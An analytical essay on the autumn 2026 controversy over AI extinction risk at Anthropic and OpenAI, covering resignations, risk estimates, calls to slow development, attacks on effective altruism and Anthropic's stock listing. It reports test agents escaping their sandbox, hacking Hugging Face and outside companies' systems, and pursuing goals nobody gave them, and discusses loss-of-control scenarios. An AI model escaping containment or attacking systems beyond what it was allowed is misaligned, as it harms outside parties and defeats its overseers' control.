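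New employees at Anthropic must stay six months before they own any of the shares in their pay package. Coxon left two months before that point and gave up all his Anthropic shares. He kept his OpenAI shares, but they are a poor explanation of what he wrote, because he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about AI.

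In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Huamani (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though the figure probably refers to views, which can include several from the same person. Polling by David Shor, which thezvi quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, suggests that the public noticed. The importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, and 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues.

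The Wall Street Journal reported that early Anthropic employees had considered buying remote land in case AI got out of control. The report made private conversations public, as Coxon had also done. His former colleagues were already familiar with what he said, and one Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public," in messages that Isaac and Conger quote in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*.

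### Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied the same evening that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

Hubinger's estimate covers the death of every human by about 2036 and excludes disasters that some people survive. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, or roughly 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger may think some years are more dangerous than others, but reading the two posts together as a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 goes beyond what he wrote.

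The figure is Hubinger's personal judgement, based on how convincing Hubinger finds the arguments and the evidence from current models. AI has never wiped out a species, so there is no past rate to calculate it from.

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named people losing control of AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, and the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than either figure, because the survey set no ten-year limit and counted outcomes short of extinction.

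He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to get one. This is arguably more damaging than his percentage, since he leads some of that work and is well placed to know. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third employee, Drake Thomas, posted that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

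All three work on safety, which attracts people who already worry about AI, so their views can't be taken as representative of a staff of thousands. But they said these things under their own names shortly before a stock market listing, which makes it easier to believe that some of their colleagues once considered buying land.

### Benton's departure

Joe Benton had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school. He managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He left in late August to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained his reasons on 11 September, three days after Coxon's post.

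In The New Indian Express's *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026), Benton said companies were spending too little on safety and warned that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He thought a technology that might cause extinction was unacceptable without more public oversight, and he wanted to inform the public from outside the company.

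### The calls to slow down

The AI industry was already nervous before Coxon's post on 8 September. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon admitted that its own test agents had attacked outside companies' systems. Later that month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI development. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

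Dario Amodei joined them on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down the most advanced models. Since about that summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, so its abilities might grow faster than people's understanding of them. The Hugging Face attack had also shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

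He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether safety promises are being kept.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

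Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models show dangerous behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. Amodei's position was therefore consistent with the February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

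Sam Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to "pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public.

The agreement was real, but at first they gave up little for it. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and on 28 August the company had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Isaac and Conger also report that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed to slow down. OpenAI gave up more on 28 September, just after the Journal's report, when it cancelled the release of its latest model because it had seemed too dangerous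 in testing, according to the Economist leader in Hindustan Times.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. According to ynet, he sees the dangers as computer science problems that engineers can solve with the right system design. Nvidia had just launched software that lets developers set firm limits on what AI agents can do.

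The summer's incidents partly support Huang. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, another reprinted Journal article, reports that Anthropic and its testing partner accidentally left the internet connected, an ordinary mistake that better engineering could prevent. But OpenAI's agents escaped on their own from an environment that its engineers had meant to seal. Huang also has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train their models.

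### The attack on effective altruism

Trump responded on Sunday 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), he told Huang the next day, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

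On 24 September, two days before the likely date of the Journal's report, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo circulating in the White House. A Trump political adviser who does not work there wrote it, though later reports called it a White House memo. The adviser writes that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also names both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network. That exaggerates Dario's part, since other people founded the movement's main organisations.

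A second hostile document, of unknown origin, reached the White House before Amodei's dinner with Trump on 27 September. It called Amodei a Democrat who did not trust the president. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) does not mention the land idea, though a story about Anthropic staff planning to flee would have supported the attack.

The administration's main practical objection to slowing AI development is that China will not slow down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, argued this in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He accepts that AI carries risks but thinks companies can manage them. He also thinks a company that cannot control its product should leave the work to others. China dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", which supports his point about competition.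 According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

Whose view is better depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. A slowdown gives up an advantage for little benefit if that is very unlikely. But if it is fairly likely, winning the race would do little good, because an American system could escape human control as easily as a Chinese one.

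Pirate Wires' July essay *Misanthropic altruism* (2026) makes a more serious version of the memo's complaint about "families". It objects that effective altruists treat a parent's special love for a daughter as an evolutionary defect. Most people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and a theory that denies this needs strong arguments. But many effective altruists ask only that people give some of their money or time impartially, and someone can care about the suffering of shrimp without ranking shrimp above families.

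Other critics fear the movement's power. ABC Color reported that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both a small enlightened group claims to know where history is going and restricts everyone else for their own good. The comparison is unfair to people who ask elected governments to make the rules, but it is stronger against people who build the technology themselves because they trust nobody else with it. Criticism also came from outside Trump's side, including from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

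### The charge of an organised campaign

Sacks believes that a network of groups linked to effective altruism, which he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", stirs up fear of AI to win tougher regulation. Roytburg (2025) reported the accusation in November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned. It therefore predates Coxon's post, which gave Sacks new material.

Sacks's case relies partly on timing. The pro-Sacks newsletter *Follow the Power*, by amuseonx, says the Journal published its story about the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon announced it. Three AI safety campaigners shared his post within 15 minutes. Two of them worked for groups that had received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. Amuseonx concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

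The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further and alleges a premeditated effort that included the July letter. Its evidence is mostly shared funders, past jobs and political donations. It also cites the fact that a leader of a group behind the letter has an account on effective altruism's online forum. In a small field with few donors, connections like these would exist even without a coordinated campaign.

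Stronger evidence comes from an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. It found that a communications firm had worked with Coxon on media appearances and had tried to book him an interview for the day after his post. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon replied, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was false or at least misleading.

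Coxon had told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. That is compatible with organised publicity, and people with a big announcement often brief a newspaper first, but it does not show that anyone planned his resignation, let alone that Anthropic did. Nathan Calvin, one of the campaigners who quickly shared his post, also criticised Anthropic's weaker safety policy, and Amodei had to answer that criticism in October. Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon said about the risks.

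### The movement's answer

Peter Singer replied in October with *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, in which he writes that he at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He points to GiveWell, whose recommended charities have received more than $2.6 billion from donors. GiveWell estimates that these gifts will save over 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 per life. Singer also defends the concern about AI as older than effective altruism, since the computing pioneer Alan Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s.

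Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a 9 November AFP report in Khaleej Times. He said some of the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand, and that the movement should explain them better. He acknowledged that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said global health and development had received much more money for years.

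This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the movement is only about AI, but a weaker one to critics of its influence, because a movement can shape an industry without spending much, through the people who work there. Robinson himself was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Economist defended effective altruism against the charge of fanaticism, noting that many recent incidents resembled scenarios effective altruists had blogged about years earlier. But it also argued that by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, effective altruists had added competitors to the race and probably brought the danger closer. Trump's allies had no reason to make this criticism, since they want faster progress.

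## Reactions to the report, September to December 2026

The Journal's report on the land idea drew very little direct comment. At least five outlets repeated the story within about two weeks, but only ynet and Huxiu built an argument on it. Much more appeared that autumn about Anthropic's culture, wealth and stock market listing, and most of it would probably have appeared without the report.

### Few direct responses

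DoNews ended its brief with a one-line comment that the plans reflected deep worry in the industry about advanced AI. The Korea Daily mentioned the search for land in its opening paragraph and last sentence but drew no conclusion from it. Most of the article was about resignations, the attack on Hugging Face and the dispute over regulation.

Later writers on the same themes did not mention the idea of buying land. It is absent from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) ("Anthropic puts up 320.8 billion yuan: is it paying for its AI doomsday theory?"), an essay of 19 October that goes through the company's alarming statements of the previous six weeks, and from CNN's profile of 17 November, whose whole subject is Anthropic's preoccupation with existential risk.

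These writers may have doubted the story or never seen it. More likely, they had better material in Hubinger's statement, made under his own name, that AI might kill everyone. That is more shocking than unnamed colleagues looking at land, and much easier to check.

### Sincere fear or marketing

Some people suspect that AI companies predict disaster in order to advertise. 凤凰网 puts the suspicion well: when Anthropic warns that AI could destroy humanity, it also tells the world that it owns something powerful enough to do so. The land idea seems to count against this, because the employees were talking about running away among themselves, not to the public.

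But talking about buying land takes little commitment. In an office where people discussed extinction over lunch, somebody might join such a conversation to be sociable, or because it was fun. Suppose half of the employees were truly afraid, and that one in ten of them talked about buying land, as did one in 20 of the others. Two-thirds of the talkers would then be truly afraid, compared with half of the whole staff, so the talk would be only weak evidence of sincerity.

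Buying land would be better evidence of the employees' sincerity than talking about it, since few people would spend several hundred thousand dollars just to fit in with their colleagues, though some buyers would mainly want a holiday home. No purchase is known, so any argument that the employees were sincere has to rely on what they said.

The suspicion also falls mainly on Anthropic's leaders, and the retellings don't show that any of them took part. An executive could exaggerate a danger for commercial reasons while the company's researchers sincerely feared it.

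The leaders' actions that put the company at some disadvantage are more informative. According to 凤凰网's translation of the profile in The Information, a director suggested at a private meeting early in 2026 that Anthropic run a campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused immediately because he thought this technology raised more existential questions than earlier ones had. During that summer's World Cup, the company ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

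In August the technology investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of feeding public hostility to AI and opposition to new data centres. Amodei agreed that the hostility was a serious problem but blamed it on a lack of trust rather than on warnings about AI. Anthropic's advertisement with gravestones also promotes the company, and a reputation for honesty may help it win cautious customers.

The strongest evidence against the marketing theory is in a 凤凰网 essay that is sympathetic to it. The essay reports that when Amodei addressed investors on 14 October, he still stressed safety but did not mention human extinction. If extinction were his sales pitch, he would probably not have left it out when speaking to people who were about to buy shares.

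The fear at Anthropic is probably mostly sincere, and Coxon's decision to give up his shares is much stronger evidence of that than the land idea. The fear could still be mistaken. *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that fearing such a disaster is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The columnist also argues that if Anthropic's leaders really are frightened of AI, they have more explaining to do, because they are building it.

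### An exit from a shared risk

Both direct responses make a version of this complaint. Ynet's writer argues that if the scientists who build AI see a real chance that it will destroy civilisation, no internal code of ethics or philanthropic statement can reassure the public. The writer compares AI today with nuclear technology just after the Second World War, and wants binding international agreements like the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The writer fears that governments won't agree to anything until they have seen the danger in a disaster like Hiroshima.

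The case for treaties doesn't depend on the land idea, because governments have the same reasons to regulate a dangerous technology whether or not its makers plan to hide from it. The land idea helps only with the writer's claim that engineers shouldn't be trusted to decide, and the argument for that claim relies on bunkers that nobody has shown to exist.

Nie Feng's essay in Huxiu makes the accusation of a double standard more directly. Nie begins with the guns, gold and land that Sam Altman described in 2016, then turns to an interview, reported by Reuters on 4 October 2026, in which Altman argued that society must put up with some bad things, such as hacking, fraud and misuse, to get the benefits of AI and leave people free to use it as they choose. Nie presents both Altman and the Anthropic employees as people who ask the public to accept a risk while arranging their own escape.

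Nie's comparison is unfair to the employees because it combines Altman's words with their private worries and attributes the result to an "elite". Altman runs a rival company, and nobody has reported that the employees who considered buying land asked the public to tolerate anything. The harms Altman listed are also far smaller than the catastrophe the employees feared, and by October their own chief executive was calling for slower development.

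The complaint is older than the Journal's report. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, had already described rich men preparing for a collapse that their own technology might cause. The Journal's report extended the complaint to employees, who have less power over what their companies do.

One reply is that buying a refuge is ordinary insurance, since a family that insures its house against fire doesn't want a fire and nobody calls it hypocritical. But the family didn't create the hazard, so a closer comparison is a chemical plant owner who moves his children upwind of the plant. People would be right to be angry with him, but the main wrong is running a plant that may poison the town. Moving the children harms nobody if the plant is safe enough to run, and if it isn't, he should close it even if he lives next door. The move matters mostly as evidence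 that he doesn't believe his own assurances.

Anthropic's employees had given no such assurances. The company warned investors of existential risks in its prospectus, and several of its researchers gave starker warnings in public, so the land idea doesn't reveal a belief they were hiding.

They would also have remained in nearly as much danger as everyone else. In the earlier example, an employee's land reduces her chance of dying in a catastrophe with survivors from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. Adding Hubinger's 10 per cent for an extinction that no refuge would prevent brings her total risk to 13 per cent without the land and 12 per cent with it. The land therefore removes one-thirteenth of her risk and does not protect her friends or most of her relatives.

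An exit can still do harm if it makes people less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Drivers with generous insurance, for example, have less reason to avoid a crash. But an employee who still faces twelve-thirteenths of the original danger should be almost as cautious as before. The effect would be larger if she wrongly believed that the land made her safe, and would matter most if she were one of the few people who decide whether to release a model. The employees who thought about escaping may also have been the most worried, and therefore the most careful.

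Owning shares could tempt Anthropic's employees to be less cautious far more than owning remote land could. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) reports that when trading opened on 19 November, the company's 5,300 employees had an average wealth of $59 million on paper. About 600 of them, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million. A long pause in development could destroy much of that wealth.

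Part of Nie's argument still holds. Nie writes that the builders may choose where to put their shelters, but they have no right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Unlike the public, employees accepted the danger along with their pay and can resign. In The Atlantic, Charlie Warzel made a similar point about the whole industry without mentioning land. According to The Week's summary, he argued that AI's most influential figures are treating progress as unstoppable and holding everyone "hostage", although people are still free to refuse. This objection is about consent, so it would be just as strong if no AI researcher planned to flee.

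### The charge of a cult

Several critics called Anthropic or effective altruism a cult that autumn. They based this mostly on evidence other than the land search, although looking for land in the wilderness because the world is about to end sounds like something a religious sect would do.

In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation. The essay appeared on 18 September, about a week before the Journal's report, so it is not a response to the land idea. Torres, who used to be much more sympathetic to the movement, pointed to its part in Sam Bankman-Fried's career and to the Oxfordshire estate that the foundation Effective Ventures bought for $18.5 million. Torres compared the movement's leaders to television preachers who live in luxury while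 preaching modesty.

These complaints about money and honesty are serious, but luxury and hypocrisy are common in organisations that nobody would call cults. A cult is usually a closed group that follows a leader, holds a fixed set of beliefs and makes it hard for members to doubt or leave.

Amodei has unusual influence at Anthropic. An investor told The Information that he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic gives employees a bound copy of his long essay on AI's benefits, and he once wore a loaf of bread on his head to a meeting of developers, according to Freedom Bunker. He addresses the whole company twice a month in talks called "Dario Vision Quests". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post profile that describes the nickname as a joke and says his essays,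 memos and talks have established a "constellation of beliefs". People who can joke about their leader's visions have kept some distance from him, though they may still agree with most of what he says.

The evidence on beliefs is mixed. Thezvi reports in *AI #191* that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. A sect would be unlikely to split so evenly over when its central prophecy will come true. But the split is over how fast AI will advance, and is weak evidence of whether employees feel able to question the company's purpose. When Vendrov's lunch companion questioned it in 2022, the response was an awkward pause and a nod.

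People can also leave and criticise the company afterwards. Coxon did so to an audience of millions. Vendrov published his unflattering memoir and encouraged former colleagues to add to it. He left some things out to respect his confidentiality agreements, but such agreements are normal at technology companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from the testing group METR nearly the same access as its own employees. According to 凤凰网, they can publish what they find, and the company can ask them to remove sensitive details but cannot block publication.

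Critics on the political right don't accept METR as an outsider. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), written a month before that agreement, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate, and that its chief executive had ties to effective altruism as a student. The worry is fair, because people who share friends and assumptions may overlook the same mistakes, and Joe Benton had just moved from Anthropic to METR. But few people can examine an advanced AI model, and most of them have worked with one another. The Blaze also calls the movement "cultish" because it puts the global good above individual people and communities. That is a disagreement about ethics, and by the same standard many religions and charities would be cultish too.

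The movement's defenders can also argue that it has no central leadership that everyone obeys. The Standard describes it as decentralised, and its followers disagree over whether to help poor people, farm animals or future generations. The Economist, in the leader that Hindustan Times reprinted, called it "admirable, but dangerous", a much milder criticism than calling it a cult.

Matthew d'Ancona's essay of 25 November works better as an attack on arrogance. He describes the company's story as one of "hubris presenting itself as morality", in which brilliant but irresponsible young people have gained enormous power over everyone's future. The Washington Post's Nitasha Tiku found a similar attitude inside the company. In a passage quoted by The Week, she wrote that employees think they know what is best for the world. A former employee told her that many therefore consider it responsible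 for the firm to acquire more power. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar sees the same flaw in some of his effective altruist students, who, he told CNN, come to think "doing good is all about them".

The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) thinks that people who judge actions only by their results can easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is good for everyone. She was writing about mansions and expensive restaurants in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, but someone could justify a private refuge the same way, by deciding that humanity will need AI researchers after the disaster. There is no evidence that the Anthropic employees reasoned like this, and they may simply have wanted to live.

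The land idea itself is weak evidence for the cult theory. A sect that withdraws from the world usually moves together to a place where its members can live by their own rules. The Korea Daily refers to "private refuges", and several households looking separately for somewhere to hide are more like ordinary American survivalists.

### Risk warnings and the stock market listing

Anthropic described its fears in its application to sell shares. The main text of a late September draft was 261 pages long. According to 凤凰网, 48 of those pages described the business and about 80 described the risks. CNN counted more than 250 uses of the word "safety" in the prospectus. In a letter, the founders named four kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control, abuse by authoritarian governments and economic disruption.

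American companies have to tell investors about their main risks, and a company that leaves one out may be sued if it happens. Lawyers therefore make risk sections long, so 80 pages are not in themselves a sign of unusual honesty. A warning about the survival of humanity is unusual, but Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left it out once senior employees had published their own estimates of the chance of human extinction, whatever the founders believed.

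On 14 October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Amodei to pause the listing. Levine helps oversee public pension funds worth more than $325 billion, about $7 million of which was indirectly invested in Anthropic. His letter cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's call for slower development and the warnings in the draft. He argued that if Anthropic wanted AI companies to slow down, it should show the same caution about selling shares.

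Levine had little leverage, since the stake was about 0.002 per cent of the funds. His argument also has a gap, because a company can sell shares without training more dangerous models, though in practice the two were closely connected. Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that Anthropic would use the money to buy computing power and beat its rivals to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can build better AI by itself. A pause would have left Anthropic with less to spend, but private investors might have made up some of the difference.

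Amodei could have replied that a pause at Anthropic alone would help less careful companies. Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February for the same reason, and the argument is no stronger here. The argument also had little to do with how fast Anthropic was selling products. Ten days after he called for a slowdown, the company released a new model, Opus 5.5, and it had released two smaller ones by 7 October. The releases did not strictly contradict him, because he had asked for limits on the most advanced models, but they made his appeal look less urgent.

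The listing went ahead on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By the next day they had fallen back towards $83. In a second Huxiu essay, a writer using the name Sleepy reported that Amodei had promised at the ceremony not to bow to commercial or political pressure. Viewers of the video kept calling the founders 伪人, a term from horror stories for creatures that look almost like people.

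Sleepy also contrasts two of those founders. Jared Kaplan has said that people would certainly lose a conflict with AI, while Tom Brown presented recursive self-improvement as a selling point for the shares. If Kaplan is right, nobody would be safe for long on remote land. The contrast is less damaging than it looks, because the founders have always believed that AI could bring huge benefits as well as disaster. According to CNN, they reason that if AI may be catastrophic, the "good guys" should control it, and if it may create a utopia, it would be a shame to wait. Both halves of that argument lead to building AI quickly, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument.

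Public shareholders may add to the pressure. In a Bloomberg column summarised by The Week, Parmy Olson recalled that after its 2012 listing, Facebook kept talking about its mission of connecting people while finding new and harmful ways to keep them scrolling. The founders' voting control at Anthropic protects them from being removed by shareholders, but employees can still watch the price of their own stock.

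Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, worries about where the wealth that doesn't stay with Anthropic's staff will go. He objects that effective altruists believe they know better than the rest of society how to spend a fortune, and he finds it alienating that Amodei once compared the value of an adult's life with an infant's when choosing a charity. Anyone who gives to one cause over another makes a similar comparison, even if they never write it down. Shultz's argument about scale is stronger, because the more money a small group gives away, the more its opinions shape what charities do for everyone else.

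### The break with former allies

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Nolan, who covered the dispute in Fortune, saw the protest as a sign of how badly the company had fallen out with people who used to be among its closest allies. In the months before the listing, some prominent figures in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic, and they now see it as a threat.

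Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was describing people he knows, and neither he nor Nolan says how many, so it isn't clear how widespread this view is.

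A careful company can be more dangerous than a careless one if it is more likely to build a dangerous AI first. Suppose Anthropic has a 60 per cent chance of being the first to build an AI that could escape human control, and would fail to contain it one time in five. A careless rival has only a 10 per cent chance of being first but would fail half the time. The chance of a disaster is then 12 per cent from Anthropic and 5 per cent from the rival.

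Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic show what had changed the allies' minds. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints his list, which includes:

- deals for about $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research;
- Claude's lead role in 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks;
- a second, weaker set of safety rules with nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally;
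- a letter telling Congress that Claude's attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which the company later walked back;
- a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei disputed parts of the list and replied with a list of what he counted as Anthropic's sacrifices. It included the delays and filters, the company's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, accepts that these choices were sacrifices and does not think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

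An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company still wants a "race to the top" on safety and remains true to its vision. This doesn't answer Adler, who could accept that Anthropic is sincere and still object to the race. The critics outside the headquarters had the same fear of AI that once led some Anthropic employees to consider buying land, and they wanted the company to stop building the technology.

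Mowshowitz thinks the choice between the two sides depends on how hard it will be to make superintelligent AI safe. If competent, conscientious engineers can do it, he finds Anthropic's approach promising despite its mistakes. If it is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, and a careful leading company could reach the danger sooner without being more likely to survive it.
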